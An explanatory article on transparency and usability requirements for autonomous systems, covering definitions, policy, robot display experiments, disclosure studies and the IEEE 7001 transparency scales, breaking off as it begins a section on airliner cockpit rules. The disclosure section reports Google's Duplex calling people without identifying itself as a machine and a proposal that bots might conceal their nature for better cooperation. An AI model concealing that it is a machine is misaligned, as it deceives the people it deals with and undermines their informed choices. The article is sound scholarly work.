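# Transparency and usability requirements for intelligent and autonomous systems

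## What transparency and usability mean, and how they entered AI policy

An autonomous system is a machine or program that selects and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Examples include self-driving cars, some weapons, and programs that reject loan applications or carry out a series of office tasks on a user's computer. Since the late 2010s, governments, standards bodies and courts have increasingly required that the people who operate, supervise or are affected by such systems be able to understand them. Most of these requirements concern transparency and usability. Transparency is the extent to which people can find out what a system is, what it is doing and why. Usability is how effectively, efficiently and satisfactorily particular users can reach their goals with a system in a particular setting. Many ideas about both come from human factors, which applies the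 study of human abilities and limits to the design of equipment and tasks.

Suppose an elderly woman lives alone with a care robot that brings her tablets at eight every morning, and one morning it does not bring her blood pressure tablet. Her doctor may have cancelled the prescription the night before, in which case the robot has done the right thing. The dispenser may have jammed, or the camera may have mistaken yesterday's empty cup for today's, so that the software counted the dose as taken. She cannot tell from the missing tablet which of these happened, and she needs to act unless the prescription was cancelled.

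### Four things called transparency

People who ask for a transparent robot may want any of four things, and a robot can provide one of them without the others.

The simplest kind of transparency is disclosing that a machine is a machine. If a patient's robot phones her in a human voice, she should be able to tell that she isn't talking to a nurse. Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council used "transparent" in this sense in its principles of robotics. *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*, a guide to the AI principle on this subject from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of 38 countries, also puts disclosure first, in proportion to the importance of the interaction. Disclosure alone doesn't tell the patient other things she may need to know, such as where her tablet is.

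For that she needs to see the system's current state. A line on the robot's screen reading "8:00 tablet not given" would be enough to make her ring the surgery. *Designing and implementing transparency for real time inspection of autonomous robots* (Theodorou, Wortham and Bryson, 2017) describes an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) in which participants received extra feedback about the failures of an imperfect system. They knew that it made mistakes, and the feedback helped them learn when to rely on it. But a display can only show the failures that the robot detects. In a study by Kim and Hinds (2006), a robot alerted its user only when its software classed its behaviour as abnormal, and Theodorou and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees a robot will detect its own misbehaviour. Sensors in the dispenser would probably detect a jam, but if the camera misread the cup,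 the screen would show the tablet as taken when nobody had swallowed it.

Explainability is a further demand. It is the ability to give a person understandable reasons for a particular output or action, such as "your doctor cancelled this prescription yesterday evening". In *IEEE P7001*, a paper on a draft engineering standard, Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) imagine a patient who can ask a care robot "why did you do that?" and, at a more advanced level, what it would do if she forgot her medicine. Answers to the what-if question would let her predict what the robot will do as well as understand its actions afterwards.

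Interpretability is the extent to which people can understand a system's inner workings directly, without a separate explanation. A short list of if-then rules for dispensing tablets is interpretable to anyone who can read it. A deep neural network, which passes data through many layers of calculation, usually is not, and even its developers cannot always be sure which factors produced a result. Publishing the program does not solve this problem. The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence (2018) observed in *AI in the UK* that source code does not include the data used on a given occasion, and that the same program may behave very differently with different data. Winfield and colleagues report that the drafters of the engineering standard also worried about explanations, because a machine-made account of what happened is itself an interpretation and can introduce errors.

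The fourth thing is a set of records for investigators. Traceability is the ability to reconstruct afterwards, from records, how an output or action came about. If the woman has a stroke, a coroner will want the camera images, the version of the schedule and the timed sequence of commands to the dispenser. The usual model is an airliner's flight data recorder. Good records can still be useless to the patient on the morning itself, because they may not be legible, meaning readable by people, without an engineer's tools. Unlike a status line, they also reduce her privacy, because a machine that records everything in a bedroom stores a great deal of private life.

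### Usability, misuse and calibrated trust

The standard definition of usability comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018) describes it as the extent to which specified users can achieve specified goals "with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction in a specified context of use". Effectiveness covers accuracy and completeness, so for the robot it means all the right tablets at the right hours. Efficiency concerns the time, effort, money and materials used to achieve the result. Satisfaction covers physical, cognitive and emotional responses, including whether the robot frightens her. ISO reviewed the standard in 2023 and confirmed it as current.

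Because this definition refers to specified users, goals and settings, it makes usability an outcome of use rather than an attribute of the product, and nobody can call the robot usable without naming all three. A visiting nurse may find it excellent while a patient with failing eyesight cannot work it at all. Transparency also depends on the person. Theodorou and colleagues note that a manufacturer could claim transparency by putting technical documentation online, but a user would then have to find, read and understand it, and some users could not.

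The standard terms for what goes wrong when people and automation fit badly come from a 1997 review by the psychologist Raja Parasuraman and the engineer Victor Riley. They called over-reliance on automation "misuse", and neglect or under-use of it "disuse". Their third term, "abuse", refers to designers and managers automating a task without due regard for the effect on human performance. A health service that bought the robot, cut the nurse's visits and left the patient to supervise the machine would be committing abuse in this sense, and would make misuse and disuse more likely.

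Parasuraman and Riley named false alarms as a common cause of disuse. Designers often choose an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the event is, and when the event is rare, most alarms can be false. If the woman forgets ten of 1,000 doses, and the robot's alarm catches nine of them but also sounds by mistake after 5% of the doses she has taken, it will give about 50 false alarms. Fewer than one alarm in six will be real, so she will reasonably learn to ignore them all, including the nine real ones. A less sensitive setting would cause fewer false alarms but miss more forgotten doses.

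People can rely on automation too much or too little. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew let it drift off course for 24 hours. It also describes paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. The paper defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability, and distinguishes it from reliance, which is behaviour. A patient may trust the robot and still not use it, because setting it up takes longer than opening the packet.

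Trust in a system is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is in the situation. Trust above that level is called overtrust and tends to lead to misuse, while trust below it is called distrust and tends to lead to disuse. Lee and See add two finer measures. Resolution is how much trust changes when the system's capability changes. It is poor if the robot's error rate rises tenfold after a software update and the woman's trust barely changes. Specificity is whether she trusts the right parts of the machine, so that she can rely on it for the morning tablets and doubt it over eye drops.

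For all of this, she needs a serviceable mental model, a working picture of what a system does and will do next, but not a complete understanding of the robot. Lee and See argue that trust guides reliance when complete understanding is impractical. Human-factors researchers describe two common ways a mental model fails. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Mode confusion is a user's mistaken belief about what an automated system is currently controlling. For example, she may think the robot is managing the tablets when her daughter has switched it to cleaning only.

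### Why more information can make a system harder to use

Showing everything a robot can show may make it more transparent to an engineer but less so to the woman it helps. If the screen also carries the battery level, the grip force, the camera's confidence score for an empty cup, the schedule's version number and a scrolling list of commands, she may stop reading it, including the line about the tablet. Theodorou and colleagues warn that exposing all information at all times to all types of user can overload people until the system becomes unusable. A robot's control program may call on the elements of its plan thousands of times a minute, faster than anyone can follow, so designers of any display for humans have to choose what to leave out.

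Theodorou and colleagues cite a study by Tullio and colleagues (2009) in which users without a technical background neither understood nor retained technical inputs such as sensor readings, but could grasp at least basic ideas of machine learning. This suggests that the level of detail is a bigger obstacle than the difficulty of the subject. Theodorou and colleagues propose showing a completion bar or a plain sentence by default, with the plan and the sensor data available to anyone who wants them. They offer this as design advice and call the link between a user's background and the detail she needs a hypothesis.

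Besides overloading people, explanations can make them over-confident in a model, as Kaur and colleagues (2020) found in a study of explanation tools reported by Winfield and colleagues. For the care robot, over-confidence may be the more serious problem. A patient who gets no explanation knows she lacks information, but one who reads "dose already taken" under a reassuring icon has a reason to stop checking, even though the robot may have misread the cup. A clear display therefore has to show uncertainty, for instance by indicating that the camera reading is uncertain and asking her to look.

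### How the terms entered policy

The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, a resolution of 16 February 2017, asked the European Commission to propose legislation on robots. It said that it should always be possible to give the rationale for any AI-assisted decision with a substantive impact on people's lives, and to reduce a system's computations to a form humans can understand. It also said that advanced robots should carry a "black box" that records every transaction, including the logic that contributed to each decision. A model "licence for designers" in the annex added that people should be able to identify robots as robots, and called for tracing tools that would help explain a robot's behaviour, "even if limited", to experts, operators and users. The resolution thus grouped disclosure, reasons and records under one principle of transparency. The resolution was a request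 and the annexed code of conduct was voluntary, which may be why members could write "always" about systems that their developers often could not explain.

The House of Lords committee examined that difficulty a year later. Its witnesses spoke of transparency, interpretability and explainability, sometimes interchangeably, and the committee chose "intelligibility" for the broader issue. It distinguished technical transparency, which lets experts see how a system has been put together, from explainability. It doubted that full technical transparency was possible for some systems, or that it would help most people even where it was possible. The statistician David Spiegelhalter told the committee that giving "everybody everything" could be actively unhelpful, because users need information they can access, understand to some extent and criticise. The lawyer Chris Reed asked legislators to say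 whether they wanted an account of the decision process before anyone uses a system, or one that testers could recover afterwards by running the system again in the same circumstances.

Several witnesses disputed the whole requirement. Some thought it unrealistic to hold machines to a higher standard than human decision-makers, whose reasoning can be impenetrable too. Others feared that restricting developers to methods they fully understood would limit what AI could achieve. Experts from the University of Edinburgh proposed licensing critical systems based on standardised tests of their results, regardless of how the systems worked internally. For the robot, that would mean counting missed doses over many thousands of trials.

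Such a count would protect patients in general better than any explanation could, because a robot that explains itself clearly may still perform badly. But nobody could use it to work out why this patient's tablet did not come this morning, or whether she should take one now. The committee favoured explanations, and called it unacceptable to deploy a system with a substantial impact on a person's life unless the system could generate "a full and satisfactory explanation" for its decisions, even if that meant delaying the use of deep neural networks. In safety-critical fields, it wanted regulators to have the power to require more transparent kinds of AI, even with some loss of accuracy.

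The OECD took a milder line than the Lords. Its council adopted a set of AI principles on 22 May 2019, the first intergovernmental standard on AI, and G20 leaders endorsed principles based on them the next month. The council revised them in May 2024, after chatbots and other generative systems had spread. The OECD (2024) told its ministers beforehand that the update would clarify what information developers and operators should provide to others. The revised text says they should foster a general understanding of AI systems, "including their capabilities and limitations", make people aware when they are dealing with one, including at work, and enable people harmed by an output to challenge it. They are expected to give plain information on the data, factors and logic behind an output only "where feasible and useful", so the OECD allows inexplicable systems that the Lords would have kept off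 the market. Its stated reasons are that explainability can reduce accuracy, harm privacy or security and burden small firms. It also does not generally expect anyone to publish source code. The revision moved traceability, which covers records for investigators, from the principle on transparency to the one on accountability.

### The reasons given, and how far agreement goes

Safety, accountability and contestability are among the reasons for transparency that recur in these documents. Autonomous systems fail, and for safety, people need to notice the failure in time and find its cause afterwards. Without a record of what happened, the robot's manufacturer, the pharmacy and the nurse can each blame the others, and Winfield and colleagues consider accountability impossible without adequate transparency. Contestability, the ability to challenge an outcome, matters most when a system makes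 decisions about people who never chose to use it. To challenge a decision, people need reasons specific enough to dispute.

The last reason, trust, is ambiguous. The Lords wanted intelligible systems so that AI could become a trusted tool, and the OECD hopes for more "acceptance and trust". British parliamentary researchers, in the briefing *Interpretable machine learning* (2020), relay experts' warnings that unclear decisions may hold back adoption. In these passages, the aim is to increase trust. Human-factors researchers instead want trust to match performance, so an honest display on a mediocre robot ought to lower it. Theodorou and colleagues acknowledge the conflict, noting that some machines, such as a companion robot for children, may be more useful the more people trust them, and that transparency could then make them less useful. A government that wants transparency to increase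 uptake and one that wants it for safety may therefore write the same requirement but judge its results differently.

Jobin and colleagues (2019) surveyed 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI. Transparency appeared in 73 of them (87%), more than any other principle. Winfield and colleagues, who cite the figure, complain that each document has its own vague definition. The 87% shows agreement on the word, not on its meaning. An expert group advising the European Commission, for example, defined transparency as a combination of traceability, explainability and communication, while the OECD tied it to understanding and challenging outcomes.

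In 2017 only a few countries had a national AI strategy. By January 2024 the OECD had recorded 1,020 AI policy initiatives in 70 jurisdictions, covering all aspects of AI. *Operationalising the OECD AI Principle 1.3*, the Digital Policy Alert's comparison of AI rules around the world, finds that governments share two concerns, that AI increasingly passes for human and that its workings are opaque, but have chosen different requirements to address them.

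Prabhakar and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, compared the policies of seven countries and the European Union as they stood in August 2026. The EU has a binding AI Act, and South Korea has a comprehensive AI statute. The United States has no comprehensive federal law and relies on existing agencies, voluntary standards and the states. Britain relies on its sectoral regulators. Japan's 2025 act uses guidance, requests for information and public disclosure, without penalties for private firms. Prabhakar and colleagues caution that voluntary guidance can describe a practice in more detail than a statute does, yet carry no penalty for ignoring it. Their comparison covers written policies but not enforcement.

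Even binding principles have to be turned into requirements that a buyer can check. In *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements*, Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues (2026) argue that public bodies rarely do this when they buy AI systems, which leaves the supplier to decide how people interact with the system. They propose that a tender state which aspects of the system's behaviour need explaining, to whom, and at what stage, and that representative users test the system before the buyer accepts it. For example, a town buying care robots would require that patients be told of a missed dose, and the reason for it, at the time, and would watch some patients try the robots. Without such clauses, they warn, a system can include a control that people cannot use in practice because the interface is poor or they have too little time. They have not yet tested the proposal on actual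 purchases.

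## Robots: the EPSRC principles and the IEEE transparency standard

Roboticists tried to settle what a machine should reveal about itself before most governments had an AI policy. In September 2010 two British research funders, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and the Arts and Humanities Research Council, held a retreat on robotics for people from technology, industry, the arts, law and the social sciences. The group drafted five rules and put them online in 2011, and *Principles of robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2017) published them formally. Unlike Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which tell robots how to behave, the rules address the people who design, sell and use robots, because the group regarded a robot as a tool and held that humans are always responsible for its actions.

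### The fourth principle

Under the fourth rule, designers should not make robots deceptive in a way that exploits vulnerable users, and the robots' "machine nature should be transparent". The commentary gives the example of a robot toy, which may bring real comfort to people who cannot keep a pet. Once they grow attached, the manufacturer could claim that the toy has needs and charge them or their families for meeting those needs. *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* (Bryson, 2016) gives the example of an owner who hires a house-sitter so that the robot will not be lonely.

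The group considered modest measures enough. It said in its commentary that a robot may give the impression of real intelligence, and that this is sometimes desirable, provided that anyone who owns or interacts with the robot can find out what it is and "perhaps" what its makers built it to do. The drafters compared this to lifting the curtain in *The Wizard of Oz*. They wondered whether every robot should carry a visible bar code, or whether owners should be able to look up its functions in a public register, which could also name the person legally responsible for it. They found this the hardest of the five rules to word and left the details open. A bar code on a care robot would probably satisfy them, but it would not help a patient whose robot had failed to bring a morning tablet.

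Bryson, one of the drafters, recalls that the funders feared the British public would reject robots as it had rejected genetically modified food, and wanted to turn press attention towards safety. She says the academics had all seen people become confused about what robots are and invest their own identity in them. They thought companies and governments could exploit this confusion, for instance by presenting a robot as responsible for human lives.

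Some roboticists object that their robots depend on deception, because a lonely person may feel better only if the robot seems to care. Bryson thinks this should be tested by experiment, but doubts it is true, since people become emotionally engaged with fictional characters and with objects that plainly cannot think. Others object that the rule denies that robots could ever be more than ordinary machines. Bryson replies that people will still have made the robots, and that if AI did change what it means to be a machine, designers could comply by telling users about the change.

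The rule also does not define deception. Sharkey and Sharkey (2021) call the rule a step in the right direction, but note that researchers disagree about what counts as deception in a robot and when designers should avoid it. Suppose a care robot tilts its head when a patient talks about her late husband. The rule does not help designers decide whether this is a courteous signal that the microphone is on or a pretence of sympathy.

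### What a user should be able to ask

A manufacturer could meet the fourth rule with documentation that few patients would ever read. Theodorou and colleagues at the University of Bath argued for a stronger requirement, in which transparency covers a robot's ordinary decisions as well as the errors and anomalies that other researchers had mostly focused on. Under their definition, a user should be able to request accurate, understandable information at any time about the robot's capabilities, goals, progress towards those goals, sensor inputs and reliability, along with reports of unexpected events.

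This would help with errors that a robot cannot detect, such as mistaking yesterday's empty cup for today's. A patient who asks the robot for its progress and sensor inputs could learn that it marked the eight o'clock dose as taken because of a picture of a cup, and she would know that the cup was old. But she has to ask, so the definition helps only if she suspects something is wrong.

Theodorou and colleagues then say that, to keep all this information usable, designers should decide which of it is relevant, how much detail to give and how to present it.

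Which information is relevant depends on the person's role, since an engineer needs raw sensor readings and a patient does not. The right amount of detail also depends on the kind of robot and its purpose. A display for a swarm of small robots might treat the swarm as one entity and show averages instead of separate reports from each robot. A military robot does dangerous work under a professional operator, so its designers should display and record far more information than the designers of a robotic receptionist.

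The Bath researchers knew of no study that compared pictures with sound for presenting a robot's decisions. They doubted that speech could keep up with a robot's control program, and preferred a diagram whose parts light up as the robot uses them. Wortham and Rogers later tested speech in *The Muttering Robot*. People understood their robot significantly better when it spoke its choices of behaviour aloud, and the gain was comparable to that from a visual display. Speech would suit a patient with failing eyesight, but she might switch off a robot that talked all day in her bedroom.

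The Bath group worries that transparency could make a companion robot less useful. In *Robot Transparency, Trust and Utility*, Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2016) suggest that people value a companion partly because they believe it has purposes of its own and sees them as important to those purposes. Someone who can see that a robot's only goal is to keep her company may stop feeling valued by it. A human or animal shape raises a similar problem, since it may make a robot easier to use while hiding its machinery.

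The evidence they cite is mixed. A television can be company even though everyone knows it has no mind. But in a 2006 study of robots in an American community hospital, the robots were not transparent enough. Nurses kept asking whether a robot was supposed to do what it was doing or whether they had made a mistake, and they sometimes took correct behaviour for an error. Transparency therefore probably makes a delivery robot more useful. The Bath group hoped to show that a companion robot could be both transparent and emotionally engaging, but had not yet done so.

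### Experiments with a live display

In *Improving Robot Transparency*, Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017) tested whether seeing a robot's decisions helps people who have had no training with it. Their robot, R5, is a low-cost tracked machine that wanders looking for humans. Its program has six ranked goals, including roaming, avoiding obstacles, detecting a human, protecting its motors and sleeping to save its battery, and a more urgent goal can interrupt a less urgent one. A display showed the goals as a labelled diagram in which the active parts lit up. The researchers did not explain the diagram.

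In the first experiment, 45 people watched a five-minute video of R5 in a pen with objects and a researcher. The experimenters split them into two groups with similar backgrounds, and only one group's video included the display. Afterwards participants described in their own words what the robot was doing and why. A marker who did not know which video each person had seen scored the answers for accuracy from 0 to 6. The average was 1.86 without the display and 3.39 with it (p = 0.0065, so a gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time if the display made no difference).

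In the second experiment, 55 adult visitors to a science centre in Bristol watched the real robot for at least three minutes. The researchers switched the display on for some periods and off for others. Accuracy averaged 1.89 with the display off and 3.52 with it on (p = 0.0013). The share of visitors who said they understood what the robot was trying to do rose from 50% to 89%, whereas in the video experiment it had risen only from 68% to 74%.

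The scores suggest that a simple diagram can nearly double an untrained person's understanding, but that most people who saw it still missed a good deal. Even some participants with science or engineering degrees invented purposes for the robot. One thought it was mapping the room so it could throw something into a bucket, and another that it was aiming for a black spot in a picture. People without a good mental model seem to build one from whatever is around them, and the display only partly prevented this.

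The display did not make R5 seem more intelligent in either experiment. But in the video experiment, 65% of those who saw the display said the robot was "thinking", against 36% of those who did not. The researchers had expected the opposite, since seeing the machinery ought to discourage people from comparing the robot to a human. They suggest that participants thought moving around a room was easy and were surprised by how many steps it involved. With the real robot, the difference was much smaller (56% against 46%) and could easily have arisen by chance. Still, a display meant to reveal a robot's machine nature may lead some people to credit the robot with more of a mind, which is a problem for the fourth principle.

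Visitors who saw the display also reported more positive feelings. Twelve of 27 said they were happy, compared with 5 of 28 who did not see it, though the overall difference in reported emotion fell just short of statistical significance. This is mild evidence against the worry that transparency makes a robot's company less enjoyable, but R5 is a search robot, and nobody had lived with it.

The main result has a few limitations. The science-centre visitors who saw the display were on average eight years younger than those who did not, and more of them had technical degrees. This might explain part of the gap, although the matched groups in the video experiment showed almost the same gain. The labels on the display were legible, so some people may have just read the words "Detect Human". Nobody in either experiment had to depend on the robot. The results show that a display improves people's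 mental models, but not whether it also leads to calibrated trust.

### What disclosure costs

The fourth principle also makes a narrower demand, that people should know they are dealing with a machine. In 2018 Google demonstrated Duplex, an automated assistant that booked restaurant tables by phone in a voice with human hesitations, and critics called it deceitful for not identifying itself as a machine. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) asked what such a machine would lose by doing so.

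The experimenters recruited 698 people online to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players separately choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. About half the participants played at least 50 rounds with another person, and the rest with a bot, a program running a learning algorithm. The experimenters told some of each group the truth about their partner and misled the others, so they could separate the effect of playing with a bot from the effect of believing that one's partner is a bot.

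People cooperated in 46% of rounds with bots and 41% with humans, mainly because cooperation declined between humans but stayed steady with bots. But when people knew that their partner was a bot, they cooperated about ten percentage points less, which wiped out the advantage. This drop was not significant in the first round, but it appeared in the second and third, whatever the partner had done, and persisted through all 50 rounds. The experimenters also told another 190 people that their partner was a bot and that people do better if they treat the bot as a human. This advice had little effect on how they behaved.

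The algorithm may have made things worse. It starts with the payoff of mutual cooperation as its target and lowers the target when it earns less. As the target falls, it becomes less likely to seek cooperation. People who knew it was a bot defected more, which lowered its target further and made it less likely to seek cooperation with them.

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues suggest that people might agree to let machines conceal their nature in exchange for better results. A machine could not ask permission at the start of a call without giving itself away, so people would have to consent to a general policy. They compare this to orchestras that audition musicians behind a screen. As they partly concede, the comparison is weak in that an audition jury knows something is hidden from it, while a person on the phone to Duplex may not. Their experiment covers only one kind of cooperation, in a game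 with small stakes.

Later experiments have found the same reluctance in other games. *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners* (Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2025) shares two authors with the 2019 paper, so it is not a fully independent check. The experimenters assigned nearly 2,000 people to groups of four to play 20 rounds in which each player could put tokens into a common pool, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. Every player was human, but in some groups the experimenters told each participant that the other three were machines. Any difference between the groups therefore came from the label, not from machine behaviour.

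People who thought they were playing with machines contributed an estimated 2.4 to 4.0 fewer tokens per round. The gap persisted when players could see each other's contributions, and when they could pay either to reward or to punish each other. It disappeared only when they could both reward and punish. Makovi and colleagues suggest an explanation, which they call exploratory, that with rewards alone people seemed to test how little they could give a machine and still earn a reward, and that the threat of punishment stopped this. When the experimenters described only one or two of the other players as machines, people gave as much as they did in groups they believed to be entirely human. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) likewise finds that when players see only anonymous group totals, the group's behaviour, not the partner labels, predicts cooperation.

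Disclosure may also affect people who never meet the machine. In two experiments with 4,171 participants, Harrell and Traeger (2025) found that people who interacted with a bot cooperated less, both with it and with the next human they met.

In some settings, though, people make worse choices when they aren't told which partners are machines. In *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives*, Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) had participants choose which of two candidates to trust with ten points. The chosen candidate received triple that amount. Before learning whom the participant had picked, each candidate stated how many of the 30 points they would return if chosen. Some candidates were bots running OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, which offered to return 19 points on average, against 11 for humans in the same groups. Without labels, participants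 picked bots and humans about equally often. They came to expect the humans to return more than they did, as if crediting them with the bots' generosity, and made more poor choices than participants in all-human groups. When the experimenters labelled the bots, participants avoided them at first, but over ten rounds came to choose them more often than the humans.

The 2019 result probably differs because people had less chance to learn about the bots. Jiang and colleagues let participants compare two kinds of candidate and kept the bots' generosity constant. In the prisoner's dilemma, people had one partner, no alternative to compare it with, and a bot that grew less cooperative as they did. On this evidence, disclosure does put machines at a disadvantage at first, and whether that lasts depends on whether people can find out that the machine deserves better. The EU AI Act and other laws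 that require disclosure accept this disadvantage.

### The IEEE standard

The experiments measured what people understood, but a manufacturer or buyer also needs a way to state how transparent a product should be and to check the result. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that publishes technical standards, set out to write a standard for this that covers all autonomous systems, from robot toys to software that recommends loans. *IEEE P7001*, a paper that Theodorou and Wortham from the Bath group helped write, describes the draft. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) reports that the IEEE has since ratified it. The published version, IEEE 7001-2021, may differ in wording from the draft described here.

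The IEEE standard defines transparency as the transfer of information from a system or its designers to a stakeholder, meaning anyone with an interest in how the system works. The information must be honest, relate to the causes of a decision or action, and be in a form meaningful to the recipient. Because stakeholders have different needs, the standard has five separate scales, for users, the general public (including bystanders), safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each scale runs from 0 (no transparency) to 5. The drafters set level 1 at what a well-designed product of the day would already offer. They deliberately made the higher levels harder, and some required techniques still being researched.

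Winfield and colleagues give abridged definitions, for robots, of two of the scales:

| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual that sets out how the robot will behave in different circumstances | A device that records the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and the robot's physical outputs |
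| 3 | A function that answers "why did you just do that?" | The same log in an existing open or industry-standard format, with high-level decisions added |
| 4 | A function that answers "what would you do if…?" | The reasons for those decisions as well |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools that help investigators visualise the log |

The levels for investigators are cumulative, so a robot cannot reach level 4 without meeting levels 2 and 3. The levels for users are not cumulative, so a designer may offer a simulation instead of a manual.

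For the general public, level 1 requires a system to identify itself as a machine at the start of any interaction, which is close to the fourth EPSRC principle. Level 2 adds information about its sensors and the data it stores. At the lower levels, certifiers get a specification and evidence of testing. At higher levels, they may get a simulation of the robot, its source code or details of its training data. Lawyers first get proof of a certified quality-management system, then an ethical risk assessment, ethical governance processes, and full audit trails for all of these. The risk assessment can follow BS 8611, a 2016 British standard on the ethical design of robots that incorporates the EPSRC principles.

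A company can use the scales before or during a product's design to write a System Transparency Specification (STS), which sets the levels the product should reach. It can also use them to write a System Transparency Assessment (STA), which records the levels an existing product reaches and the evidence for each. Winfield and colleagues illustrate both with invented products. They assess a talking teddy bear at levels 1 and 2 for users, level 1 for the public and level 2 for each expert group. Their specification for a hospital vacuum cleaner sets level 3 for investigators and level 4 for lawyers, but only levels 1 and 2 for users because, they argue, a machine with so few behaviours can signal them with lights and sounds. Writing down why a higher level is unnecessary is one of the more useful parts of the exercise, since a buyer can then dispute the reason.

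### A care robot, specified and assessed

A robot that gives tablets to a woman living alone carries risks that neither product does, so the example below scores one. The levels are invented for illustration. The manufacturer writes the specification before design begins, and an assessor examines the finished robot two years later.

| Group | Specified | Assessed | What the assessor found |
|---|---|---|---|
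| Users | 1, 3 and 4 | 1 and 3 | The robot explains its last action. The manufacturer dropped "what if" answers after they proved wrong in trials. |
| General public | 2 | 1 | It announces that it is a robot, but nothing shows visitors where its camera is. |
| Certifiers | 3 | 3 | The manufacturer supplied its test records and a simulation. |
| Investigators | 4 | 2 | The log includes reasons for decisions, but in the manufacturer's own format. |
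| Lawyers | 3 | 2 | The company carried out an ethical risk assessment but set up no governance process. |

A buyer learns most from having both the specification, which lists promises, and the assessment, which lists findings. From the assessment alone, a buyer would see a robot with respectable scores. By comparing it with the specification, the buyer can see that the manufacturer failed to deliver the function that would have let the woman ask what happens if she forgets a dose. A town could put the specification in its tender and ask for the assessment on delivery, which would supply some of the checkable requirements that Abbasi and colleagues found missing from public purchases.

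The robot scores only level 2 for investigators, even though its log contains the reasons for each decision. The levels are cumulative, so it cannot score higher until its log follows an existing standard, and no such standard existed for robots in general when Winfield and colleagues wrote. Their own specification for the vacuum cleaner still requires level 3. Cars already had one standard for event recorders, and another was being developed.

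The users' score overstates the robot's transparency. The abridged wording of level 3 covers the robot's previous action, not an action it failed to take. A designer who reads this literally could pass level 3 with a robot that can explain why it came into the room but not why it came without the tablet. The test is also whether the function is demonstrably present, which an assessor can confirm without checking whether patients understand the answers. In the Bath experiments, most people who could see the display still misread parts of the robot's behaviour, which suggests that this gap is real.

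Honesty is even harder to assess. The drafters say that information complies only if it is neither false nor deceptive. If the camera misreads the cup, the robot will tell the woman she has taken her tablet when she hasn't, even though it is reporting its records accurately. An assessor who tested the function on a morning when the camera read the cup correctly would find no fault.

A system complies with the standard if it reaches just level 1 for a single group, so a care robot with only a decent manual would qualify. Winfield and colleagues warn that stating only that a product complies would be misleading, and want companies to publish the full set of scores. They also want the adequate levels for each product to be set through an ethical risk assessment, so two manufacturers of similar robots could aim for quite different levels and both follow the standard correctly.

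### Recorders, ergonomics and adoption

The investigators' scale depends on a robot having a recorder similar to an airliner's flight data recorder. Alan Winfield, who led the paper on P7001, and the Oxford researcher Marina Jirotka called this device an "ethical black box" in 2017. The P7001 draft requires a recorder but describes its functions only in general terms. Logging sensor data, commands and movements is technically easy, but logging the reasons for decisions requires access to the control program's internals, which manufacturers normally keep closed to outsiders. An independent firm therefore could not simply add a full recorder to someone else's robot. Winfield and others have since drafted an open standard for ethical black boxes in social robots, the kind of common format that the care robot in the example lacked.

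Privacy is the main difficulty in a home. The hypothetical vacuum cleaner avoids it because its log contains no personal data. A care robot's log has to contain such data, since an investigator who wants to know why a patient missed her heart medicine needs to see what she took, when, and what the camera recorded. Theodorou and colleagues add that any data a robot makes retrievable can attract hackers, and that companies or governments may use it for profiling. The EPSRC group considered a robot that monitors a vulnerable person round the clock, and said that its data should be kept only for a limited time. A recorder that overwrites itself after some weeks would meet that requirement, but it would lose the evidence of any harm discovered later.

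ISO approached robots through usability, publishing a technical report in 2020 on the ergonomics of robotic, intelligent and autonomous systems in the same series as its definition of usability. The report covers robots, automated vehicles, sensors built into buildings, and software agents that act without being asked. It also covers the effects of several such systems on the same person, as when a care robot wakes a patient to take a tablet while her smart lighting keeps the room dark so she can sleep. The report informs designers but sets no requirements, so nobody can certify a robot against it.

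The drafters of IEEE 7001 said they would judge its success by whether people applied it to real systems and whether it led to more specific versions for fields such as healthcare or automated vehicles. There is little evidence of industrial use. Researchers cite the standard, but published assessments of commercial robots are hard to find. Manufacturers may still use it, since the standard is voluntary and they can write transparency specifications for their own engineers without showing them to customers.

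## Airliner cockpits: the Boeing 737 MAX and the rule on predictable equipment

IEEE 7001 is voluntary for manufacturers of care robots, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an airliner against binding rules before it can enter service in the United States. One of those rules, section 25.1302 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, took effect in July 2013 and covers much of what robot designers call transparency and usability. In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX 8 airliners crashed after flight-control software reacted to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down. All 346 people on board died.

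### What the rule requires

Accident analyses had found that crew performance and error were significant factors in most accidents involving large aircraft, and the FAA accepted that flight deck design can contribute to those errors. A working group recommended explicit design requirements in 2004. Europe's regulator, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), adopted them in 2006, and the FAA followed with *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013).

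The rule covers equipment that pilots use from their normal seats to fly the aircraft. The manufacturer has to show that a qualified crew, trained on the equipment, can safely perform every task that goes with its intended function, using each item alone and in combination with the others. The current text, *Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew* in the eCFR (the government's online edition of its regulations), then sets out four clauses.

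Clause (a) requires controls that let the crew do these tasks, and the information they need to do them.

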